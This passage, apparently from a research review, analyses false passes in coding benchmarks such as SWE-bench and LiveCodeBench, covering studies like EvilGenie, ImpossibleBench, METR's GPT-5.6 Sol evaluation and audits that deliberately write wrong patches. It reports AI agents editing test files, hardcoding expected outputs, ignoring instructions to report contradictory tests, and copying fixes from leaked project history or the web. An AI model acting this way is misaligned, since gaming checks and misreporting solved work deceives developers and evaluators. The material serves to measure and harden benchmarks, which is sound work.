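For a whole benchmark, the limit is the average of p/(p + q) over the tasks, and it can be much lower than the share of passing solutions that are correct after one attempt. Suppose a model solves one task 90% of the time with no false passes. It never solves a second task, but its wrong solutions to that task pass 10% of the time. With one attempt at each, 10% of the passing solutions are wrong. With unlimited attempts, both tasks end in a pass and half of the passing solutions are wrong, because the model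 keeps trying the second task until a wrong solution passes.

Stroebl and colleagues observed this pattern using at least 200 solutions per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. D rose with the number of attempts because models solved many tasks within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, on which false passes were more likely. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they class 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of solutions correct, and 42% as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct solution and 25% of wrong ones. With these values, one attempt is correct 56% of the time, and unlimited attempts raise this to only 72%, although every task would eventually have a passing solution.

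A strong model with one attempt can therefore be more accurate than a weak model with unlimited computing. On both benchmarks, several models had accuracy limits below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. The researchers could see this only because they scored the final answers with the extended tests. If they had used the original tests for both selection and scoring, they would have counted every false pass as a success.

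They then asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong answer does harm. A correct submission earned 1 point, a false pass lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing solution scored 0. When the penalty for a false pass was 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even if computing was free. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero. D rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

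The mathematical argument for a limit applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, but the measured limits depend on the extended tests being right. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP+ tasks on which every solution that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, since this suggested a faulty reference solution. That check would miss a test that wrongly rejects only some solutions. Zhang audited apparent false passes on MBPP and could confirm fewer than half as wrong, so the true limits for that benchmark may be higher.

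Iyengar's later work supports the limit. The formula also holds if the system generates all N solutions first and picks one of the passing ones at random. Compared with tests that accept the same correct solutions and no wrong ones, the loss in accuracy on a task is at most N × q. If q is 0.5%, ten attempts lower accuracy by at most 5 points, so a modest number of retries can be nearly as good as with tests that have no false passes. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests and found that the public tests accepted no wrong ones on most tasks, but f was much higher on a minority. Further attempts are therefore harmless on some tasks but mostly add false passes on others.

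A system can also exceed the limit if it has another way to choose among passing solutions. Iyengar used an AI model to estimate how likely each patch for SWE-bench Verified tasks was to be correct. With two or more attempts, submitting the highest-scoring patch resolved more issues than picking at random from the patches above a pass mark, for every pass mark tried. On a set of difficult science questions, however, the answer with the highest combined score from several graders was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for answers selected using a single AI grader's verdict.

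## Honest mistakes, special-cased answers and tampering

The formulas for false-pass rates make no distinction between wrong solutions that pass because the model misunderstood the task and those that pass because it cheated. Better tests prevent only some kinds of false pass, so the right remedy depends on the cause. There are four ways a model can get credit for a task it hasn't solved.

An honest mistake is a real attempt at the task with an error that the tests miss. A special-cased answer is code fitted to tests that the model can see, such as a function that returns the expected output for each tested input but has no general method. Tampering is interference with the tests or the program that runs them. A leaked answer is an existing fix that the model finds and copies.

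| Route to a pass | Is the code wrong? | Would better tests stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Yes | Yes, if they include an input on which the code fails |
| Special-cased answer | Yes | Yes, if the model can't see them |
| Tampering | Usually | No, the grader has to be out of the model's reach |
| Leaked answer | Usually not | No, the answer has to be out of the model's reach |

A copied gold patch passes even the strictest tests, because researchers keep only new tests that the gold patch passes. Copying raises the score above what the model could achieve by itself, but it doesn't add to the share of passes that are wrong, because a copied gold patch isn't a false pass.

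The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes three safeguards for reinforcement learning. The developers graded each patch in a different environment from the one the model had worked in, to guard against tampering. They also removed later project history and other files that could expose the reference solution. An AI judge examined submissions that passed, and those it classified as successful cheating earned no reward.

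### Counting each kind

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) counted several of these behaviours in one study. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. They let the agents read and edit the test files but withheld up to 10 tests per problem. A person then reviewed every solution flagged by the withheld tests, a check for edited files or any of five AI judges.

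Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, passed the visible tests about 70 times on the 145 problems with unambiguous tests. Of those solutions, 61 were legitimate and passed the withheld tests. Two were legitimate attempts that failed a withheld test, and one had hardcoded answers. The other six were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the general problem. One of them searches for the answer when the input is small and returns a fixed value when it is large.

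Heuristic solutions are hard to classify. Gabor and colleagues count them as misaligned behaviour but not as clear cheating, and concede that some people might see them as a best effort. Six of Claude Code's nine incorrect solutions that passed the tests were heuristic, so seven of the nine were deliberate if heuristic solutions count as deliberate, but only one was if they count as honest mistakes.

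The withheld tests sometimes misclassified solutions. Three of the six heuristic solutions passed because the benchmark's tests covered the possible inputs poorly. Legitimate attempts sometimes failed one withheld test because they missed an unusual case, but a correct program could also fail for being too slow. Gemini 2.5 Pro once edited the testing script although its solution was correct, so tampering doesn't always produce a false pass.

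Hardcoding was much more common on the nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's rules. Codex, running GPT-5, hardcoded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. Tests that reject correct code can therefore lead a model to special-case answers, since an honest solution may be unable to pass.

The measured rate of cheating depends on the denominator too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) divides confirmed cheating by the number of solutions that pass the visible tests. If the denominator included every attempt, a model too weak to pass any test would appear never to cheat.

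*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants weaknesses in 89 coding environments and automatically records whether a model exploits them. This method avoids arguments about intent, but it detects only exploits of the planted weaknesses.

### ImpossibleBench

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed most of the need for judgment in *ImpossibleBench* by setting tasks whose tests no honest solution should pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to make two versions of each. Each version of the benchmark has 103 LiveCodeBench tasks and 349 SWE-bench tasks that passed a quality check. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong, so a test might require 3 where the task description implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, an added check contradicts an existing one, so the same call would have to return both 2 and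 3.

The models could read and edit the tests and resubmit after a failure. Their instructions were to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report the problem if a test contradicted the description. A model should be able to pass only by violating these instructions, so the pass rate serves as the cheating rate.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing.

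These rates depend heavily on the setup. Changing the instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving GPT-5 the option to stop and ask for human help lowered its rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to nearly zero.

The 54% comes from tasks where GPT-5 can see the tests and has no honest way to pass them. The ordinary SWE-bench hides its tests, and a model can often solve its tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat there. The 54% is therefore weak evidence of how many of GPT-5's passes on the ordinary benchmark are dishonest.

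Some passes on one-off SWE-bench tasks may also not be violations. Zhong and colleagues checked that the gold patch failed the altered tests, which shows that the tests contradict the gold patch but not necessarily the issue. An issue can leave open a detail that the gold patch settles, as in the Matplotlib case, and a model might reasonably take a visible test as the missing specification. In one task, Claude Opus 4.1 gave an outdated database option priority over its replacement, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. The researchers could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding. Passes on tasks with conflicting tests are more reliable evidence of a violation, because no reading of the issue is consistent with both tests.

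The same quality check missed broken test files because they also fail with the gold patch. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the benchmark to evaluate other models, excluded 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because their test files were broken. Some of the altered files did not compile. A special-cased answer can't pass a test file that doesn't run, so these tasks probably lower the measured rates for models that leave the tests alone.

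*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that, among 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks it attempted, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, always by special-casing. This is a small single-author preprint with a different setup, so its rates can't show whether models have improved since 2025.

AI judges were much less reliable on these tasks than in *EvilGenie*, where GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and missed no known case. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 detected 86–89% of the cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42–65% on the SWE-bench tasks. *EvilGenie* had only 12 confirmed cases, all in short programs. A model can more easily give a plausible reason for a change when the codebase is large.

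### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Researchers who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. This definition covers tampering and some uses of leaked information, but not honest mistakes.

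METR normally counts cheating as failure, and on that basis it estimated the model's time horizon at about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the runs with cheating raised the estimate to 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Each choice depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Scoring those runs as failures assumes that it would not have solved the task, which underestimates the model if it could have. Discarding them makes the horizon too long if the model cheats mostly on tasks it would otherwise fail, because most of the discarded runs would have been failures. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes measures how well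 the model can get a pass by any means, rather than how well it can solve the task.

### Leaked answers on SWE-Bench Pro

Benchmarks built from public software repairs are especially exposed to leaks, because the fix is usually online. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe how the AI company Poolside found such a leak during reinforcement learning. Over one weekend, a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The model's copies of the projects still contained later history, including the fixes. After the company removed that history, some agents looked for the answers on public websites instead.

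The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) encountered the same weakness when it ran the benchmark independently. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says that CAIS hid the project history and blocked GitHub, but does not estimate how far the leaks had raised scores.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an estimate from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, one for each public task, without being told which had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

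The share of copied answers is much larger than the inflation they cause. If 63% of the successes behind an 87.1% score were copied, then about 55% of all tasks had copied answers, yet the score fell by only 14.1 points without the leak. Opus 4.8 could apparently solve roughly three quarters of those tasks on its own. Copying is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the skill, although a copied answer doesn't demonstrate it.

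The drop only approximates inflation. Restricting the internet may also remove legitimate help, such as documentation, which would make the drop overstate inflation. But a sealed environment can't remove fixes that the model memorised in training.

In *Shortcutting the Fix*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. They removed later project history and tested three open models with and without internet access. Without access, the models scored 9 to 13 points lower. Telling them to write their own solutions, with the internet still available, had a similar effect. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for example, scored 89.6% by default and 76.9% under either restriction.

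On DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks, the models still looked for answers in more than half of their attempts. They found useful ones in only 6–17% of attempts with internet access, and cutting off access lowered their scores by 1.5 to 4.4 points.

Ludwig and colleagues identified copying by a majority vote of three AI judges. Human reviewers of one model's attempts agreed with the panel 87.8% of the time on whether the model had tried to copy and 82.3% on whether it had succeeded. Judges disagreed much more in *ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild programs from scratch and used nine judges to look for cheating when models had internet access. By majority vote, the judges flagged 20–36% of tasks for the three stronger models, but they disagreed with one another on 40–57%. Comparing scores with and without internet access avoids the need for judges, though it can't identify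 which answers the model copied.

### How common honest mistakes are

Researchers disagree about how often honest mistakes pass compared with deliberate exploits. Zhang reports that Taufeeque et al. (2026), who studied models that hardcode known test cases, mention natural false passes only briefly, as something that "rarely occurs". Zhang studied natural false passes directly, and the audit confirmed that close to half of the suspected cases were wrong. These incorrect programs looked like honest attempts.

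The two views come from different settings. Hardcoding requires the model to know the test cases, and the incentive to do it is strongest when honest solutions keep failing. Zhang trained small models on short functions with about three tests each, so a solution with an ordinary error could easily pass. SWE-bench is closer to Zhang's setting because its tests are weak and normally hidden. A model can special-case hidden tests only if they leak. Jain describes one such attempt, in which an agent obtained the tests and hardcoded the error message they required. Most false passes on SWE-bench are therefore probably honest mistakes.

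The counts are biased towards deliberate exploits because these leave evidence, such as an edited test file or a copied test value. An honest mistake looks like any other solution until somebody finds an input on which it fails. *EvilGenie* found only four legitimate attempts that passed the visible tests and failed a withheld one, across all three agents and the 145 unambiguous problems. But its withheld tests came from the same benchmark as the visible ones, so the count leaves out errors that none of the benchmark's tests catch.

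## Looking for a wrong patch that passes

An auditor can look for gaps in a benchmark's tests by writing wrong patches on purpose, rather than waiting for a model to make a mistake that the tests miss. Rajan had a language model write the wrong patches. The first version of this audit, from June 2026, reported that at least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In November 2026 Rajan lowered the count to 11, because the only patches that had passed on three of the tasks were copies of the correct fix.

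### How the audit worked

Rajan took the first 50 tasks in dataset order and dropped one whose gold patch failed in the audit's setup. This left 22 tasks from Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, and 27 from Django. For each task, Rajan showed Claude Sonnet 4 the issue text and its fail-to-pass tests, along with an excerpt from the gold patch (up to 30 lines from the start), labelled as the fix to avoid. Rajan asked it to propose up to three patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, and to rate its confidence in each. Rajan then ran every patch rated 7 out of 10 or higher through SWE-bench's grading program in the task's environment.

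Of the 127 patches that reached this stage, 25 passed, on 14 tasks. The June version made no further checks. But a passing patch may be correct even if the model meant it to be wrong, so the November version adds two comparisons with the gold patch. The first compares the changed lines, ignoring spacing and other trivial differences. It removed five matching patches, including every passing patch on three Django tasks. For the second, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a script for each remaining task. Each script runs the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks the inputs that the issue mentions. Of the 20 remaining patches, 18 gave a different result from the gold patch on at least one input, and each of the 11 remaining tasks had at least one such patch.

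Some of these patches are plainly wrong. In one Django task, web responses must accept binary data held in a Python object called a memoryview. An attack patch ignores the data and always returns the text `memoryview`. A patch for Astropy checks which functions are running and changes its behaviour only inside the two tests. Other patches are harder to fault. Another Django task is to respect an empty list of fields. The gold patch handles any empty collection, while the attack patch handles only an empty list, which is the case described in the issue.

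### How many of the 49 tasks are hackable

The count depends on how much evidence of wrongness a patch needs.

| What counts as a wrong patch | Hackable tasks | Share of 49 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any attack patch that passes (June version) | 14 | 29% | 18–42% |
| It behaves differently from the gold patch | 11 | 22% | 13–36% |
| It differs, and a person who read it judged it a hack | 8 | 16% | 9–29% |
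| It differs on an input that the issue states | 4 | 8% | 3–19% |

The eight tasks in the third row are probably the best estimate under the issue standard. The four in the last row leave out an Astropy task about properties that fail to inherit their documentation. The attack patches for that task fix only a property named `bar`, the name used in the test, and no reader of the issue would accept that. Marking inputs also missed a second memoryview patch, which crashes on binary data that isn't valid text, even though the issue was about binary data.

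The intervals are Wilson intervals, which account for the small number of tasks but assume a random sample. These tasks are the first 50 in the dataset, not a random sample, and they come from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. If the other ten projects have much stricter or looser tests, the true share could lie outside the interval.

The hackable share depends at least as much on the attacker as on the sample. Rajan gave the same instructions to Claude Sonnet 5.5 in three separate runs. It found patches that differed from the gold patch on 28, 29 and 28 of the 49 tasks, and on 35 tasks (71%) across all runs combined. The patches differed on an input stated in the issue for 12, 11 and 9 tasks in the three runs, respectively. The tests were the same throughout, so a hackable share means little without the attacker's name and the number of attempts.

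Sonnet 5.5 did much worse without the excerpt from the gold patch. The three counts fell to 14, 18 and 15 tasks, or to 5, 7 and 3 if only inputs stated in the issue are counted. It also wrote the correct fix by accident more often. Of its 91 passing patches, 28 matched the gold patch, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see what to avoid. Rajan's explanation is that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the fix itself. The model may also have memorised fixes from this well-known benchmark.

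#### Is the count a lower bound?

The June version said that "at least 28.5%" of SWE-bench Verified was hackable. More attacks can only add tasks to the list, but that makes the figure a minimum only if every patch on the list is wrong, and on three tasks none of the patches was wrong. The figure also doesn't cover the 451 tasks that Rajan didn't sample. Zhang had already cited the audit's old rates as showing that 25–28.5% of tasks accept a wrong patch.

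The corrected count of 11 is a lower bound on how many of these 49 tasks have tests that accept a patch behaving differently from the gold patch. Such a patch can still be a valid alternative, and Wang and colleagues could not decide whether most of the differing patches they inspected were correct.

Nobody outside the audit appears to have confirmed that the passing patches are wrong. Rajan read the 20 remaining patches before running the scripts, and the two methods agreed on which ones behaved like the gold patch. The agreement is reassuring, but one person designed both checks, and models from the same family wrote the attacks and the scripts. No person read any of the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5, so the higher rates depend entirely on the scripts.

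#### The same attack on newer benchmarks

Rajan also attacked several benchmarks released in 2026, whose developers had taken more care over the tests. One was *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro with 642 tasks. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours on problems that AI auditors had flagged, and the team strengthened every verifier. Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task once with the agent's normal view and once with the tests visible, and it still found a hack on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. A patch counted as a hack only if it failed an extra test that the reference solution passed.

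Similar attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE 1.1, 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 1 of 67 in Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1. The last two benchmarks consist of command-line and scientific tasks, respectively, and Sonnet 5.5 hacked them only after reading the verifier. The same attacker's success rates varied widely, which suggests that the tests differ a good deal in strength, although the tasks differ too.

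### Do models score higher on hackable tasks?

Rajan wanted to know whether ordinary models benefit from the weaknesses that an attack reveals in the tests. For each of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, Rajan compared the pass rate on hackable tasks with the pass rate on the other tasks in the sample, within groups of tasks that people had rated as similarly difficult. The headline result of the June version pooled the 134 differences and found that submissions passed hackable tasks 14.14 percentage points more often (95% interval: 11.80 to 16.48 points).

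This interval is far too narrow. It was calculated as if the 134 submissions were independent, but they all attempted the same 49 tasks, so the number of tasks limits the precision. If a few of the 14 flagged tasks happen to be easy for reasons unrelated to their tests, nearly every submission will do well on them, and adding more submissions won't cancel the error.

As a rough calculation, suppose average pass rates vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points. The difference between the averages for 14 tasks and the other 35 then has a standard error of 30 × √(1/14 + 1/35), or about 9.5 points, even with unlimited submissions. The 95% interval would run from about −4 to +33 points, which includes zero.

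Rajan's November version replaces the interval with a test that resamples tasks. The test draws 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the flagged ones and checks how often a random set shows an equally large gap. For the original 14 tasks, 8% of random sets matched the gap. For the 11 tasks that remained after the comparison with the gold patch, the gap shrank to 7.6 points, and 25% of random sets matched it. With matches this common, the June result could easily be due to chance.

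The 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run show a much larger gap of 28.6 points, which at most one random set in 2,000 reached. This is unlikely to be chance, and a good explanation is that these tasks are easier. A task counts as hackable only if the attacker's patch passes all of its tests, including those that protect existing behaviour. Passing them is easier for both an attacker and an honest model when the fix is small and self-contained, and the human difficulty ratings may not capture this.

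Rajan's data fit this explanation. In that run, Sonnet 5.5 produced a patch that passed the tests on 32 tasks, including all 28 hackable ones. Flagging all 32 tasks, whether or not the patches were wrong, gives almost the same gap, 27.1 points. When the random sets were also matched on whether the attacker could pass each task, 9% of them had a gap at least as large as the one for the hackable tasks.

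Pooling the three runs shows a weak effect. Tasks that were hackable in at least two runs had a gap of 30.9 points, and 1.4% of the matched random sets had a gap at least that large. Rajan calls this effect "real but modest", which may overstate it. Of the 39 tasks that the attacker could pass in any run, 35 were hackable in at least one run, which leaves only four with apparently sound tests for comparison. Rajan also tried several ways of flagging tasks, which made it more likely that one of them would produce a result like this by chance.

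To identify a wrong patch, somebody has to examine what the models submitted. A gap alone would not identify one, even if it had nothing to do with easiness.

### From "can pass" to "is rewarded"

The worry about reinforcement learning is that models earn rewards for wrong patches. Inferring this from the existence of a wrong patch that passes the tests requires several additional premises, and Rajan's attacks support some of them much better than others.

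| Premise | Support from the attacks |
|---|---|
| Some tasks have tests that accept a wrong patch | Strong, since several of the patches are wrong by any standard |
| Such tasks are common in training collections | Weak, from a sample of 16 R2E-Gym tasks |
| Models write such patches while trying to solve the task | Almost none, since the attacker was trying not to solve it |
| Such patches earn rewards during training | None, since the attacks involved no training |

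#### Hackable tasks in training collections

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, so its hackable share is weak evidence about training collections. Rajan therefore attacked 20 tasks from R2E-Gym. Sixteen were usable, meaning that the gold patch passed and at least one attack patch could be applied to the code. An attack patch passed on four of the 16 (25%, with a Wilson interval of 10–50%). But on two of those four, the attacker's description of every passing patch matched the gold patch, so those patches may have been correct. Rajan had kept only excerpts of the patches and couldn't test them again, so the November version gives the result as two to four tasks. If the true count is two, the interval is 4–36%.

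*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger count, based on 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym and two other training collections, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE. All the tasks had passed the usual fail-to-pass check. An AI agent with access to the gold patch and the tests wrote wrong patches that were plausible from the issue alone, then ran them through the same scorer that grades rollouts in training. On 5,351 tasks (30%), such a patch earned the full reward.

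The large sample removes most of the sampling error, but not errors of judgment. Running a patch proves that it passes, but the claim that it is wrong rests mainly on the agent's reading of the issue. Rajan's three mistaken tasks show how such a reading can be wrong. Still, the 30% is more relevant to training than Rajan's figures for SWE-bench Verified, because the agent looked for plausible mistakes on tasks from the collections that developers train on. Liu and colleagues trained a model on 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks with the original tests.

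The problem also extends beyond code repairs. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the verifiers, and the models hacked 323 of the tasks (16%). An AI judge decided which passing attempts were hacks, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 49 of the environments by hand.

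#### What models write when they are trying

Attack patches are a poor guide to ordinary mistakes because they can be fitted to tests that models can't normally see. Of the 11 SWE-bench patches that Rajan read and classed as genuine hacks, eight were fitted to a name or value in the tests.

Studies of ordinary submissions fill this gap, though their estimates of the rate vary widely. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 passing attempts by leading models on five benchmarks. One AI agent wrote tests for requirements that an attempt seemed to violate, and kept only tests that the reference solution passed. A second agent then judged whether each test enforced something the task had asked for. By this method, 34.4% of the passing attempts were wrong.

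On DeepSWE, one of the five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passes, while Rajan confirmed only 0.9% as wrong. The two audits covered different models and attempts, but much of the gap seems to come from how much proof each required. Of the 1,344 passing patches Rajan examined, 542 (40%) gave a different answer from the reference solution on a stated requirement. Two AI reviewers agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter AI review of those 47 confirmed 12, judged 20 harmless and left 15 undecided. The 0.9% counts only the 12 confirmed patches, so it is a minimum, while many of the 542 differences may not matter.

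#### Wrong patches that training rewarded

Rajan's November version also examines patches that developers had already used for training. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks made by inserting bugs into working code. Its developers used the tests to select 5,016 attempts, trained a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B to imitate them, and released the attempts.

Rajan compared 873 of the patches, one per task, with the gold patch, after excluding those with identical changes. On inputs described in the issue, 169 (19.4%) gave a different answer from the gold patch. An AI reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong. In two reviews by different models, 6.4% were judged wrong by both and 10.5% by at least one. One of the wrong patches removed security checks from a login service. The same method gave a rate of 5.4% for 485 patches from R2E-Gym's training data. No person labelled any of these patches, and the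 AI reviewers may have been mistaken in calling patches either wrong or harmless.

The most direct evidence for reinforcement learning comes from *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made eight attempts at each of 512 tasks from the training collection SWE-Gym. The model was simply trying to solve the tasks and couldn't see the tests. Of its 1,854 distinct passing patches, 26.1% were false passes. These came from 224 of the 432 tasks that had at least one passing patch.

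A patch counted as a false pass only if two AI reviews rejected it and a script, when run, gave the same result for the original code and the gold patch but a different one for the model's patch. The different result shows that the model's patch changed existing behaviour. This rule misses incomplete fixes, so it can undercount. It can also overcount. Two of the researchers judged 15 of the false passes without seeing the verdicts, and one found 10 of the patches wrong while the other found 12. If those proportions held for all the false passes, the rate would be about 17–21%.

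In the same study, the researchers turned their scripts into extra tests for 143 tasks and used them to re-grade the model's patches from reinforcement-learning runs that had used only the original tests. Throughout training, the extra tests rejected about 19% of the patches that had passed the original tests and earned the full reward.

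## Re-testing patches that benchmarks had accepted

Researchers can also re-grade the patches behind a benchmark's public leaderboard by running the ones that passed against tests that the benchmark did not use and counting how many fail. A failure counts only if the gold patch passes the same test. AI systems wrote these patches while trying to solve the tasks, so most of their errors are ordinary ones, and the benchmark has already counted every passing patch as a success. If every rejected patch is really wrong, the share rejected is a lower bound on D, the share of passing patches that are wrong.

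Three studies have applied this method to SWE-bench Verified, and they got their extra tests in different ways. Depending on the study, from about 1% to almost 30% of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests failed the extra ones.

### Tests that the benchmark leaves out

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a project's other test files can serve as extra tests. Wang and colleagues ran all of them on the 877 passing patches from CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They counted a patch as incorrect if it failed a test that the gold patch passed. To exclude flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably, they repeated these tests 20 times with the gold patch. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as a check for spaces at the end of a line.

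On this basis, 68 patches (7.8%) were incorrect, and the three systems' resolve rates fell by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. One task was to make Django encode session data, the information a website keeps about a visitor, in an older format. CodeStory's patch passed the benchmark's tests, but its output was incompatible with Django's existing function for decoding that format, and a test of that function failed. Such failures are strong evidence because developers wrote these tests to protect behaviour that the project already had.

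Wang and colleagues then built PatchDiff, a tool that searches for cases in which a patch and the gold patch behave differently. PatchDiff selects up to ten functions that existing tests call directly and that lead to the changed code. It then prompts GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. The prompt includes both patches, the surrounding code and examples of how developers' tests reach the change. The model gets ten tries per function and up to two rounds of repairs. PatchDiff keeps a test only if it passes in all 20 runs with one patch and fails in at least one of 20 runs with the other.

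PatchDiff found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%), and the developers' tests had missed 215 of these. Wang and colleagues compared PatchDiff with two other test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches whose Python version those tools supported. PatchDiff found differences for 56 patches and the other tools found none, although CoverUp wrote tests for 40. Finding no difference is therefore weak evidence that a patch is correct.

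A difference doesn't prove a patch wrong either. Wang and colleagues judged a sample of 77 of these 260 patches by hand and left most of them undecided. Of the 22 they found certainly incorrect, 11 broke something that had worked before and 6 fixed only part of the problem. Another 3 included faulty changes unrelated to the issue, and 2 contained plain coding errors, such as referring to an error type that the code never defined.

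| Result | Patches | Share of the 877 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed developers' tests that the benchmark skips | 68 | 7.8% |
| Behaved differently from the gold patch on a generated test | 260 | 29.6% |
| Either of these | 283 | 32.3% |
| Certainly incorrect (extrapolated from the 77) | about 97 | 11.0% |

Wang and colleagues calculated the last row by assuming that 28.6% of all 260 differing patches were incorrect, the same share as in their sample. That gives about 74 patches, to which they added 23 that had failed the developers' tests but that PatchDiff had not flagged. This implies that the three systems' resolve rates were about 6 percentage points too high on average (6.4 in the paper's main text, 6.2 in its abstract). Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 8% to 14%, allowing for sampling error alone.

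Another estimate from the same data uses all 68 known failures directly. The sample included 66 patches that the developers' tests had not caught, and 11 of these, or one in six, were incorrect. If the same share of all 215 such patches was incorrect, that adds about 36, for a total of 104 patches, or 12%. By this count, the projects' existing tests would have caught about two thirds of the certain errors.

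Both estimates probably miss some errors. Nobody inspected the patches that passed the developers' tests and that PatchDiff did not flag, and a stronger model than GPT-4o mini might have found differences in some of them. One researcher did most of the sorting and consulted a second only on doubtful cases, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree.

### UTBoost

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to extend the benchmark's own tests. Given the issue, the original tests and the codebase, the model chose the files where new tests belonged, then the functions, then the lines. The researchers collected 61 versions of the new tests for each task. Whenever the gold patch and an AI system's patch gave different results, two researchers read the tests and patches and agreed on whether the original tests were too weak.

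One task was to make seaborn, a library for statistical charts, fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test used data with missing values in both columns. A patch from IBM's SWE-1.0 removed the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed a new one in which only one column had missing values.

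Yu, Zhu and colleagues found weak tests for 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench whose bug fixes are more self-contained. On those tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 Verified patches that had passed the original tests (16%) and 170 of 599 in Lite (28%). These percentages exclude every task where the new tests rejected no patches, so the shares for the whole benchmarks would be much lower.

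The paper's headline figure is 345 wrong patches, 176 from Lite and 169 from Verified. The new tests caught 262 of them. The other 83 were found only after the researchers fixed the grading program, which had been misreading test logs. When the entry for a test ran over two lines, the program could mistake a comment for the test's name, as when it recorded the name of one Django test as "Regression for #9362". Errors of this kind affected more than half of the tasks in both subsets. They account for 77 of the 169 wrong patches in Verified, so nearly half of that figure is not evidence of weak tests.

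The corrections changed scores slightly. Amazon Q Developer Agent, then the leader on Verified, fell from 55.0% to 53.6% and tied with devlo, which fell from 54.2%. The method can find weak tests only in tasks that at least one system has passed, which made up 81.6% of Verified.

### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

Boxi Yu is the first author of both *UTBoost* and *SWE-ABS*, which is the source of the Django password example. *SWE-ABS* uses GPT-5 and gives it more information, including the gold patch.

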